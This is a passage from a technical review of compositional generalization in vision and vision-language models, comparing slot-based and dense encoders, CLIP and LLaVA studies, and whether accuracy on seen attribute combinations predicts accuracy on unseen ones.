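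This result is compatible with the 2018 result in which Shi and colleagues' XNM, given true scene graphs, scored 100% on both CoGenT conditions, because the two systems use the correct labels very differently. XNM reads only the label it needs, using a fixed step that training cannot change. To find red cubes, it scores each object once for "red" and once for "cube", then takes the lower score. Neither score depends on whether the two labels have occurred together before.

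Kapl and colleagues' answering model has no such fixed steps. Its layers can mix an object's properties with each other and with the words of the question in any way that lowers the training error. If gravel teapots never occur in training, the model can learn to treat "gravel" as evidence against "teapot", and no training example would correct this. It would then be wrong about a gravel teapot even though its input correctly lists both properties. Shi and colleagues also trained XNM with the programs for CLEVR's questions, whereas the answering model had to learn how to answer each kind of question from questions and answers alone.

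The tests differ in difficulty too. CoGenT's training images include two thirds of the colour and shape pairs, while the hard CLEVRTex set includes a fifth of all types, which covers about half the shape and material pairs if the types are drawn at random. When the learned answering model trained on 40% or more of the CLEVRTex types, it came close to XNM's perfect result. Kapl and colleagues did not test a system with fixed operations on their hard sets, so it is unknown how much of the remaining loss such a design would prevent.

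On MOVi-C, fixed operations might not help much, because some of the loss probably comes from shapes missing from training. The medium sets of CLEVRTex and MOVi-C contain the same share of types, but the model given true properties lost 2 points on CLEVRTex and 15 on MOVi-C. If the types were drawn at random, about a third of CLEVRTex test objects would have a new pair of shape and material, while about a third of MOVi-C test objects would have a shape that was absent from training. Correct labels for those shapes would be of little use to the model, because it never learned what they mean.

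### One vector for each object

The study's main aim was to test object-centric representations, which describe a scene with a small set of vectors, ideally one for each object. DINOv2's representation is dense, meaning it has a vector for every image patch. One object is therefore usually spread over many vectors, and the vector for a patch at an object's edge may mix two objects.

Slot attention is the usual way to get one vector per object. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) describes it as an iterative procedure that starts with a fixed number of vectors called slots. Each patch's attention is divided among the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Each slot is then updated according to its share of each patch, and the two steps repeat. This competition tends to make the slots represent different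 objects.

Kapl and colleagues used three cycles and seven slots, one for the background and one for each of up to six objects. They trained the slots to reconstruct DINOv2's patch vectors, which requires no labels. The resulting model, DINOSAURv2, represents an image with 7 vectors of 256 numbers each, instead of DINOv2's 256 vectors of 384 numbers each. They also made a similar slot model from SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images and text.

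Slots separate objects but don't necessarily separate the properties of a single object. The slot for a denim teapot is one vector, which may mix shape and material together or may be a sum of separate shape and material vectors, as in the grid experiments. Any benefit for new combinations of properties is therefore indirect. It probably arises because the answering model no longer has to work out which patches belong together. Kapl and colleagues similarly suggest that slots make information about objects easier to extract.

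### Where slots help, and by how much

The table shows DINOSAURv2's accuracy on unseen combinations minus DINOv2's, in percentage points:

| World | Layers in the answering model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 2 | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 2 | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| MOVi-C | 2 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| CLEVRTex | 5 | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | 5 | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
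| MOVi-C | 5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

With two layers, slots did better than dense vectors on almost every set, and by a large margin on CLEVRTex. With five layers, dense vectors did better on all three easy sets, and the two were nearly equal on the hard ones. The SigLIP2 pair had similar results. Its slot version did better on all nine sets with two layers, but with five layers the difference on the hard sets was between −0.8 and +0.9 points.

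*Are Object-Centric Representations Better at Compositional Generalization?* says in its plain-language summary that object-centric models "clearly win whenever data, training diversity, or computational budget is limited". That is too strong for limited training diversity alone. With the larger answering model, slots did not trail on the hard sets as they did on the easy ones, but they had no clear lead either. The paper reports accuracies without margins of error, so differences of less than a point mean little.

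The comparison depends partly on the number of slots. On CLEVRTex with the larger answering model, the 11-slot version scored 85.7%, 74.3% and 56.8% after training on the easy, medium and hard sets, slightly above DINOv2 even after the easy set. The five-slot version, which has too few slots for a scene of six objects, scored only 71.9% after the easy set.

The advantage of slots in computation is more solid. Each training step of the answering model takes about four times as much computation with DINOv2's vectors as with seven slots. On easy Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match DINOSAURv2's best score, and finished 3.5 points ahead with three times the computation. On hard Super-CLEVR, it was still 0.4 points behind with three times the computation. In a preliminary study, *Object-Centric Representations Generalize Better Compositionally with Less Compute* (2025),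 Kapl and colleagues had reported a larger advantage, with slots beating DINOv2 on unseen combinations using four to eight times less computation.

These figures include only the answering model's computation, not the 300,000 steps used to train the slots for each dataset. That training also adapted the slots to the synthetic images. DINOv2's own vectors had no such adaptation, which might explain part of the slots' advantage.

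Two other ways of reducing the image to seven vectors did worse than slots. One groups similar patches and averages each group, with no training. With the larger answering model, it cut DINOv2's score on easy CLEVRTex from 85.4% to 52.8%. The other learns to summarise the patches while the answering model trains, and scored 78.9%, compared with 82.5% for slots. Using few vectors is therefore not an advantage in itself. Kapl and colleagues also trained a similar summary to reconstruct DINOv2's vectors, as the slots do, and it worked less well. This is some evidence that the competition between slots matters, not only the extra training, although they note the alternative may have needed more tuning.

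### Fewer images, more types

Kapl and colleagues then trained on between 1,024 and 32,768 images from each set and compared the results with training on all 40,000. On MOVi-C with the smaller answering model, slots did better than dense vectors at every training-set size and level of diversity. With the larger answering model, DINOv2 overtook slots only when trained on all 40,000 images from the easy and medium sets.

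Nearly all the models were at least as accurate on unseen combinations after training on about 16,000 images from the easy set as after training on all 40,000 from the medium set. The easy set has twice as many object types, which made up for the smaller number of images. This agrees with the grid experiments, where adding combinations helped far more than adding images, and extends that result to full scenes with questions.

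However, variety made little difference in small training sets. On MOVi-C, the easy, medium and hard sets gave similar results up to about 8,000 images, and with few images both DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2 struggled to beat a question-only baseline trained on the full data. A model that cannot yet answer questions about familiar objects has little to apply to new ones. Doubling from 8,000 to 16,000 images raised accuracy more for the sets with more types. For sets with few types, accuracy could level off or even fall with more images, much as LXMERT got worse at recognising rubber cylinders in CLEVR-HOPE as its training data grew.

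### Slots on photographs

The benefit of slots has not carried over to larger models and real images. Singh and colleagues connected several slot-based encoders to language models with about 3 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far larger than the answering models used in the synthetic worlds. In one of their tests, SugarCrepe, a model must choose between a correct caption and one with a small change, such as swapped attributes, so random guessing would score 50%.

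| Encoder | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise instead of an image | 49.4% | 53.3% |
| DINOSAURv2 | 76.0% | 78.2% |
| Best slot-based encoder | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| DINOv2 | 82.1% | 88.1% |

DINOv2's lead fits the pattern in the synthetic worlds, where dense vectors did best with a larger answering model and plenty of varied data. Seven slots can also hold less detail than the 196 vectors DINOv2 supplied here. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) reports that slot-based methods consistently did worse than dense vectors in large vision-language models and often lost information about objects' attributes. Neither result contradicts the advantage Kapl and colleagues found with small answering models, because a caption in SugarCrepe may describe a combination that was common in training.

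## Pretrained vision-language models, whose training data are not controlled

Tests such as SugarCrepe can't separate systematicity from memory, because the models they evaluate were trained on enormous collections of captioned images from the web. A model that recognises a red cube may have seen thousands of red cubes in training. CLEVR has been public since 2016, so some of these collections may include its images.

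As *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* notes, the training data of current multimodal models are opaque, so researchers can only look for leaked test items afterwards, for example by searching for overlapping strings of words. This search might find a copied exam question but won't find a red cube in the background of a photograph if the caption doesn't mention it.

Web data also omit many combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* charts which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. Most of the possible pairs never occur. Some of these gaps are expected, since the chart pairs words like "liquid" and "electric" with "bed" and "cheese", but even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing.

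Captions are an imperfect record of what training images show. A photograph of a doll's house may show a tiny seat that its caption doesn't mention, and a caption with the words "red" and "cube" may describe a wooden cube on a red table. Neither an empty cell nor a filled one therefore proves whether the training images included the combination.

The evidence also comes from two kinds of model. Contrastive models such as CLIP turn an image into one vector and a caption into another, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. They can rank captions but can't write an answer. Generative models such as LLaVA pass vectors for many parts of the image to a language model, which writes the answer. Many of them use CLIP's image encoder, but a weakness in how CLIP ranks captions doesn't necessarily carry over to them.

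### Counting pairs in the training data

Researchers can count what is in a model's training data if the data are public. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs of objects that had never all appeared together in the training data of the model being tested. They took a list of 945 nouns from earlier work and counted an object as present in a training example if the caption named it and an image tagger also found it. The model had to rank the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, among its top ten.

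The models did about as well on new combinations as on known ones when searching for photographs, and slightly worse on new ones when searching for captions. In both tasks, success rose steadily with how often the individual objects appeared in training. The researchers averaged these frequencies with a geometric mean because they assumed that the chances of picking out each object multiply. A model with a 90% chance of picking out a dog and a 30% chance of picking out a violin would then have a 27% chance of finding a picture with both, so the rarer object limits the result.

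That assumption also shows that the test only requires recognising each object separately. A search engine could find all the pictures with dogs and then discard those without violins, using no information about how the two are related. Recognising a red cube requires more, because the colour and the shape must belong to the same object.

The definition of a new combination is loose. A photograph of a dog, a sofa and a lamp counts as new if all three never occurred together in the training data, even if every pair was common. By this standard, 89–98% of the photographs in the caption search were new. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest counting pairs as a next step.

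Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, did count pairs, and found that they matter. They measured each pair of words in LAION-400M's captions by its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

**PMI = log (share of captions with both words ÷ (share with the first × share with the second))**

If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% of captions by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero at that rate, positive above it and negative below it. PMI divides by the words' separate frequencies to account for the fact that rare pairs often consist of rare words, which are hard for a model anyway.

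The researchers then had an image generator draw 200,000 pairs, each combining an object that CLIP had to name with some other thing. They also pasted small pictures of other objects into ordinary photographs, and tested versions of LLaVA-1.5 on two existing VQA datasets. The table compares accuracy on the 5% of items with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest:

| Test | Model | Drop from common to rare pairs |
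|---|---|---|
| Generated images | CLIP | 14 points |
| Photographs with a pasted object | CLIP | 10 points |
| Open-ended questions (VQAv2) | LLaVA-1.5 | 15 points |
| Yes/no questions (VQAv2) | LLaVA-1.5 | 4 points |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | LLaVA-1.5 | 15 points |

A larger encoder barely helped CLIP. The drop on generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest version and 13.4 for the largest. Training on photographs with pasted objects cut the drop on such photographs to one point but did little to reduce it on generated images.

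The two studies differ less than their titles suggest. In the retrieval test, every object in the photograph can help the model find the right match. When CLIP has to name one object, the other object in the picture is a distraction, and it may distract the model more if the two rarely appear together.

The results for LLaVA are harder to interpret because Qu and Xie calculated PMI from the question together with its correct answer. "Banana" and "yellow" often occur together, so a yellow banana would have a high PMI and a green one a lower PMI. A model that guessed "yellow" without using the image would also do better on high-PMI questions. Qu and Xie attribute the drop to biases in the image encoder, but ruling out guessing would require a question-only baseline. They also found that LLaVA answered "yes" more readily when the words in a question often occur together.

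### Training CLIP on a known mixture

Another way round the problem is to train the model from scratch, as Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did with CLIP in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They used combinations of image style and object class. For example, a model might train on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats, then have to recognise sketches of dogs.

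All the models in the table below took the same test, on sketches of classes that most of them had never seen as sketches:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes among the answer options | 19.2% |
| Photographs, and sketches of classes outside the answer options | 27.1% |
| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
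| The same, and sketches of other classes among the answer options | 28.1% |
| The same, and sketches of classes outside the answer options | 36.9% |
| Several styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding sketches of other classes made the models slightly worse if those classes were among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models were using a shortcut much like the cube rule. If training includes sketches of cats but none of dogs, a model can learn that a sketch is never a dog. When they replaced the added sketches with sketches of classes that could not be answers, accuracy rose by eight or nine points.

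The last row provides a comparison that CLEVR-HOPE lacked. The test images are the same throughout, so the 16-point difference between 28.1% and 44.3% can't come from harder test items. The corresponding difference on clip art was nine points. But these models were trained on far less data than the CLIP models in general use, so the size of the loss may not carry over to them.

### Fine-tuning on some coloured shapes

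Researchers can also fine-tune a pretrained model on chosen combinations. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) used CLEVR-style images with eight colours and four shapes, and held out some of the 32 colour-shape pairs. They tested CLIP, ViLT (a Transformer that processes image and text together) and a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion. None of the three is a generative vision-language model like LLaVA.

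In the one-object test, the model chose among all 32 pairs. In the two-object test, it chose which of three descriptions fitted one of the objects. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to the pairs used in fine-tuning:

| Test | Model | Before: seen | Before: unseen | After: seen | After: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | CLIP | 80.6% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| One object | ViLT | 50.0% | 44.9% | 94.7% | 77.2% |
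| One object | Stable Diffusion | 41.0% | 60.0% | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Two objects | CLIP | 85.3% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Two objects | ViLT | 73.8% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Two objects | Stable Diffusion | 64.5% | 58.3% | 83.2% | 72.8% |

The scores before fine-tuning show how much the two test sets differ in difficulty. CLIP's gap on two objects was 16 points before fine-tuning included one set of pairs and excluded the other, so the ten-point gap afterwards is not clear evidence of a failure to generalize. The clearest sign of a systematicity gap is ViLT's result on single objects, where fine-tuning widened the difference from 5 points to 17.5. ViLT misclassified cyan cones as blue, and grey cylinders as cubes, although it had trained on cyan spheres and on cylinders in other colours.

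ViLT's 99.3% accuracy on two objects is less impressive than it looks because the options for one unseen item were "yellow cube", "gray cylinder" and "brown sphere", so a model could answer it from the colour alone. All three models struggled to tell left from right when the options included both seen and unseen relations. Pearson and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for the two directions are very similar.

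Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in SAM3, a pretrained model that outlines the objects matching a phrase. In *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation*, they fine-tuned it on satellite images of buildings with four combinations of roof type and use, such as flat industrial and hipped residential. SAM3's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and outlining the right objects, was 15.0 on seen combinations and 4.0 on unseen ones.

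However, each roof type in that training set appeared with only one building use, so the two attributes could not be told apart from the fine-tuning data, as in the grid experiments with k = 1. On everyday objects, where the seen pairs were a random tenth of all attribute pairs, the scores were much closer, at 42.2 for seen pairs and 37.9 for unseen ones. Encoding each attribute separately and requiring all of them to match raised the unseen scores to 7.1 on buildings and 39.2 on objects.

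### Which colour belongs to which object

A model can reliably recognize red cubes and blue spheres and still mistake a picture of the two for one of a blue cube and a red sphere. Such errors can occur with combinations that were common in training, so they are not evidence of a systematicity gap.

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) presents a large test for pretrained vision-language models. A program combines 250 everyday objects with 20 colours, generates each scene with Stable Diffusion and discards images that don't match the description. The model being tested must pick the right caption for each image. In the swap test, the wrong captions swap the colours between objects. The confusion test adds every caption that can be made from the same words, allowing repeats, such as "a red chair and a red monitor".

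These are the ranges for scenes on a white background:

| Colour test | Options | Chance | 20 contrastive models | 3 generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects, swap | 2 | 50% | 55–74% | 88–90% |
| Two objects, confusion | 16 | 6.3% | 31–54% | 66–75% |
| Three objects, swap | 6 | 16.7% | 14–19% | 83–90% |
| Three objects, confusion | 729 | 0.1% | 3–12% | 32–40% |

In the swap test with three objects, the contrastive models did no better than a model that identifies which words apply to an image but pairs them at random. The best of them named the colour of a single object with about 90% accuracy, so their difficulty was in matching attributes to the right objects when there were several.

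The generative models were Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-14B. Adding a third object hardly affected them in the swap test, which is a good reason not to infer their limits from CLIP's. Sbrolli and colleagues nevertheless describe the failures as universal, because the generative models also did much worse in the confusion test.

Some of that decline is due to the test design, because the confusion test includes all the wrong captions from the swap test and adds more, so no model can score higher on it than on the swap test. People scored about 95% on the three-object version, but they chose from at most 50 captions, while the models chose from 729.

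Gemma scored 37.2%, but its score on a random selection of 50 options would depend on how many wrong captions outranked the right one in the scenes it got wrong. If only one did in each scene, the selection would usually leave that caption out, and Gemma would score about 96%. If ten did, it would score about 68%. The published scores aren't enough to tell which figure is closer, so the size of the difference between these models and people is unknown.

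Gemma also screened the pictures. A scene entered the test only if Gemma correctly answered a question such as "What color is the monitor?" for every object in it. Gemma still chose the wrong caption in 12% of the two-object swaps on these pictures. It could evidently read the colours when asked about each one separately, so its errors arose in matching a whole caption. The screening probably raised the generative models' scores, because it removed the scenes whose colours Gemma misread.

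### Parts alone and parts in a full caption

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, measured the difference between parts and whole captions directly. They took captions with up to 12 parts (objects, attributes and relations) and changed one part at a time. A model might have to choose between "There is a sofa in the image" and the same sentence with "chair", and then between two long captions that differ only in that word. Recognition is its accuracy on the short sentences. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy it loses on the long ones:

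**integration gap = 1 − (accuracy in full captions ÷ accuracy on single parts)**

| Model | Type | Recognition | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | contrastive | 69.5% | 2.3% |
| CE-CLIP | contrastive | 72.6% | 3.7% |
| MACCO | contrastive | 70.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | generative | 86.1% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | generative | 89.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | generative | 90.4% | 1.6% |
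| Qwen3-VL-8B | generative | 89.8% | 0.2% |

CE-CLIP and MACCO are versions of CLIP with extra training to help it handle combinations. CE-CLIP improved the most on SugarCrepe, by nearly six points, but its performance dropped more than the original CLIP's between parts of captions and whole captions. Its higher benchmark score came from recognising the parts better.

The generative models' small gaps are consistent with their errors in Auto-Comp, because Gandhi and colleagues removed any replacement word that already applied to something in the picture. The wrong caption therefore never gave one object's colour to another, and a model could reject it by noticing, for example, that nothing in the picture is green. Even so, the generative models became less accurate on attributes as captions included more attributes. Adding objects had much less effect.

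Models also often make mistakes about a single familiar object. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether the right answer was present inside it.

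To do this, they took the vectors for the part of the image with the traffic light and ranked the model's vocabulary by how well each word fitted them. If "red" consistently ranked above the other colours, and the vectors also indicated a traffic light, the model had encoded the information it needed. A small classifier judged this from the rankings at all layers. By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occurred even though the model had encoded that information.

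The classifier makes mistakes, so the researchers also calculated conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, based on how its outputs changed when the object became harder to see. As a further check, they made the models attend more to the object, which corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence as where it had not.

These results resemble the earlier finding that networks can encode both attributes of an unseen combination and still misclassify it. However, Veikherman and colleagues did not sort the errors by how familiar the combinations were, so their percentages don't show whether evidence goes unused more often when the combination is new.

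### Fine-tuning generative models

Fine-tuning a generative model on some attribute combinations and testing it on others would come closest to the controlled experiments, but most existing studies hold out something other than combinations.

Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, held out kinds of question. The training set had 1,996 questions about positions, colours, numbers and parts, each with two wrong answers close to the right one. The test used questions about position from a separate benchmark, CV-Bench:

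| Model | Before | Trained on all kinds | Position questions only | Other kinds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement required training on position questions. About two thirds of LLaVA-NeXT's improvement also appeared with relation words that had been used in training only as wrong answers, so the model had learned more than a list of correct words. But the gain was at most three points when the task was to judge whether a statement about a picture was true.

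The study also tested six models on 500 questions about parts and wholes, such as whether the man wears the pants or the pants wear the man, with a plain grey image in place of the photograph. The models scored 66–95% from language alone, so a high score on such questions is not evidence that a model combines anything shown in the picture.

*Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) does report accuracy on seen and unseen material. The task, Bongard-HOI, concerns the actions that people perform with objects, and the researchers tuned a small set of input vectors for a generative model called Phi. With an extra training goal based on similarity, its accuracy was:

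| | Seen action | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen object** | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| **Unseen object** | 62.5% | 63.5% |

Before tuning, the same model scored between 51% and 55% in all four cases. The study concludes that new objects and actions caused no significant loss, but each figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. Testing an unseen action also tests a new part rather than a new combination of known parts. "Unseen" refers only to the tuning data, and Phi's pretraining data very probably included most of the objects and actions.

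The training method may also matter. In the supervised fine-tuning setup of *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025), a model learns to reproduce a given chain of reasoning along with the answer. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own attempts when they pass a check. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning avoids copying the frequent patterns of the training combinations. If that holds for questions about images, it would discourage the kind of shortcut that CoGenT rewards.

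### The leading models

The generative models in these tests are small and have publicly available weights. The largest, InternVL3-14B, has about 14 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. None of the studies tested the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the reported error rates can't be used to estimate those of the best systems of late 2026. Accuracy on three-object swaps rose from chance with CLIP to nearly 90% with a later kind of model, which shows that a limit of one kind of model can quickly stop applying to the next.

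A perfect score from a leading model on CLEVR-style images would not establish that it can handle new attribute combinations, because outsiders can't check which combinations of colour and shape were in its training data. A drop in accuracy on rare combinations would be easier to interpret than a perfect score, provided the test also showed that the model could recognise each attribute separately and that the rare items were no harder in other ways.

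## Comparing the experiments: when seen accuracy predicts unseen accuracy

Models that scored above 90% on familiar combinations scored anywhere from about 22% to 94.5% on new ones. These are typical results from the experiments:

| Test | What training left out | Coverage | Model | Seen | Unseen | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenT | 8 pairs of colour and shape | 16 of 24 (67%) | Tensor-NMN | 97.9% | 72.7% | 25.2 |
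| SQOOP, k = 1 | 34 of each object's 35 partners | 1 of 35 (3%) | MAC | 99.8% | 86.3% | 13.5 |
| CLOSURE | 7 question structures | not defined | MAC | 98.5% | 73.8% | 24.7 |
| CLEVR-HOPE, size and material | 1 pair | 3 of 4 (75%) | LXMERT | 96.7% | 82.9% | 13.8 |
| CLEVR-HOPE, shape with size or material | 1 pair | 5 of 6 (83%) | LXMERT | 96.4% | 87.1% | 9.3 |
| CLEVR-HOPE, colour and shape | 1 pair | 23 of 24 (96%) | LXMERT | 95.2% | 94.5% | 0.7 |
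| Digit grid, n = 3 and k = 2 | 3 pairs of digit and colour | 6 of 9 (67%) | ResNet-50 | about 100% | about 22% | about 78 |
| CLEVRTex, easy | 20% of object types | 80% | DINOv2 | 90.9% | 85.4% | 5.5 |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 60% of object types | 40% | DINOv2 | 93.4% | 70.3% | 23.1 |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 80% of object types | 20% | DINOv2 | 92.9% | 55.4% | 37.5 |

The seen score for SQOOP is MAC's accuracy on its training questions.

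Across these rows, seen accuracy predicts the gap poorly. Easy CLEVRTex has the lowest seen accuracy but the second-smallest gap, while the digit classifier has the highest seen accuracy and the largest gap. Coverage doesn't predict the gap well either. CoGenT and the digit grid both included two thirds of the pairs in training, but the digit classifier lost about three times as many points.

The rows are not strictly comparable, partly because coverage means different things across the datasets. It refers to pairs of attribute values in CoGenT, pairs of objects in SQOOP, and complete object types with three properties each in CLEVRTex. A training set with 20% of the CLEVRTex types can still include about half the pairs of shape and material.

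The tests also require different amounts of recombination. CoGenT's average includes many questions that the colour swap barely affects, whereas every object in the unseen CLEVRTex scenes is of a new type. If a model recognises each new object 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will recognise all the objects in a question about three of them only 73% of the time.

The models also differ. LXMERT and DINOv2 start with vision components pretrained on other data, Tensor-NMN learns from programs, and the digit classifier starts from random weights. The safest comparison is among the three CLEVRTex rows, which share a model and a set of unseen test images.

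### The case for trusting the ordinary test

For many other changes in the data, in-distribution accuracy is an excellent guide. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models. In each comparison, the models trained on the same kind of data, then took both an ordinary held-out test and a test on data from elsewhere. R² is the share of the variation in the second score that a straight line explains:

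| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | Photographs collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet photographs | Photographs collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
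| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Most models lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. The relationship was closest to a straight line after the researchers applied the probit function to both accuracies. This function stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%:

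**probit(accuracy on new data) ≈ slope × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + offset**

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy on new data, but didn't shift the line. Where such a line exists, someone choosing a model for new data can pick the one with the best ordinary test score.

The strongest evidence that accuracy on seen attribute combinations could predict accuracy on unseen ones comes from Kapl and colleagues, who report correlations above 0.9 among models trained on the same set of object types.

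However, none of the shifts that Miller and colleagues describe holds out attribute combinations, and their theory suggests why that matters. They analyse linear classifiers that separate two classes of data points, each forming a round cloud. They then shift the test data in a random direction. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with the one a classifier uses to separate the classes, so all classifiers lose accuracy in nearly the same way. The proof requires the shift's direction to be independent of the classifier.

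CoGenT does not meet that condition. The colour swap reverses the link between colour and shape that training rewarded models for using, so models that rely more on the link lose more accuracy. Seven CoGenT models, from the program-based model of 2017 to DEAL in 2026, scored between 96.6% and 99.2% on Condition A. The correlation between their scores on Conditions A and B is about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only seven models.

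### A high correlation with a large loss

Correlation measures whether the models with higher seen accuracy also have higher unseen accuracy. It does not measure how much accuracy they lose. These invented numbers show three models, each trained once on a varied set of combinations and once on a narrow set of the same size:

| Model | Varied: seen | Varied: unseen | Narrow: seen | Narrow: unseen |
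|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 74% | 86% | 52% |
| Q | 85% | 79% | 91% | 57% |
| R | 90% | 84% | 96% | 62% |

Among models trained on the same set, the correlation between seen and unseen accuracy is 1. But unseen accuracy is 6 points lower than seen accuracy for every model trained on the varied set and 34 points lower for every model trained on the narrow one. Moving from the varied set to the narrow one raises seen accuracy by 6 points and lowers unseen accuracy by 22. Across all six results, the correlation is −0.27.

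If P, Q and R are all trained on the same set, someone who picks the model with the highest seen accuracy will correctly choose R. But if they use the same rule to choose from all six trained models, they will pick R trained on the narrow set, which scores 62% on new combinations, and miss the version that scores 84%.

The real CLEVRTex results show a milder version of this pattern. Combining the three training sets lowers the correlation for the 24 ordinary models to 0.49. Ten extra points of seen accuracy went with about ten extra points on unseen types for models trained on the easy set, but only about five for models trained on the hard one.

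### When a better score means a worse model

Seen and unseen accuracy can also move in opposite directions among models trained on the same data. Suppose a model sees an object's shape clearly 80% of the time and otherwise has to guess between cube and cylinder. In CoGenT, it could guess at random or go by colour:

| How the model guesses | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 90% |
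| By colour | 100% | 80% |

Training on Condition A favours the colour rule, and so does choosing a model by its score on Condition A.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) proves that a similar conflict can occur even in a simple linear model. If a feature predicts the answer in training but its relation to the answer changes enough in the test, using that feature lowers the model's error on familiar data and raises its error on new data.

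They also found the conflict in medical images, using Camelyon17, a task in which models detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training images. Miller and colleagues had already identified it as an exception to their straight lines. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten networks that differed only in their random seed, using one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten, more passes slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy on data from the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer when they trained 24 last layers together and penalised them for relying on the same features.

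They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how they sampled models. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only those trained for the full ten passes, the downward trend disappeared. The remaining models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy on the new hospital varied widely, as in one of the earlier studies. A researcher who discards every model with slightly lower in-distribution accuracy can't discover that some of them do better on new data.

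The same team found some degree of inverse correlation in four of five other datasets. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common these cases are. Other researchers' methods, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat the team's best models on both Camelyon17 tests, so the conflict is sometimes avoidable.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative. This is less likely to explain the CLEVR results, because a program computes every answer from the true scene. It may matter more for photographs with human labels or captions from the web.

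Correlation can also mislead when researchers compare two tests of generalization. Strong models tend to do well on both, which produces a correlation even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. In its study of language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore uses partial correlations, which remove the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy predicts. The same method could test whether models that do better on CoGenT's new colours than their in-distribution accuracy predicts also do better than predicted on CLOSURE's new questions.

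### Models that tie on the ordinary test

Sometimes the ordinary test can't separate good models from bad ones at all. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on altered photographs:

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
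|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

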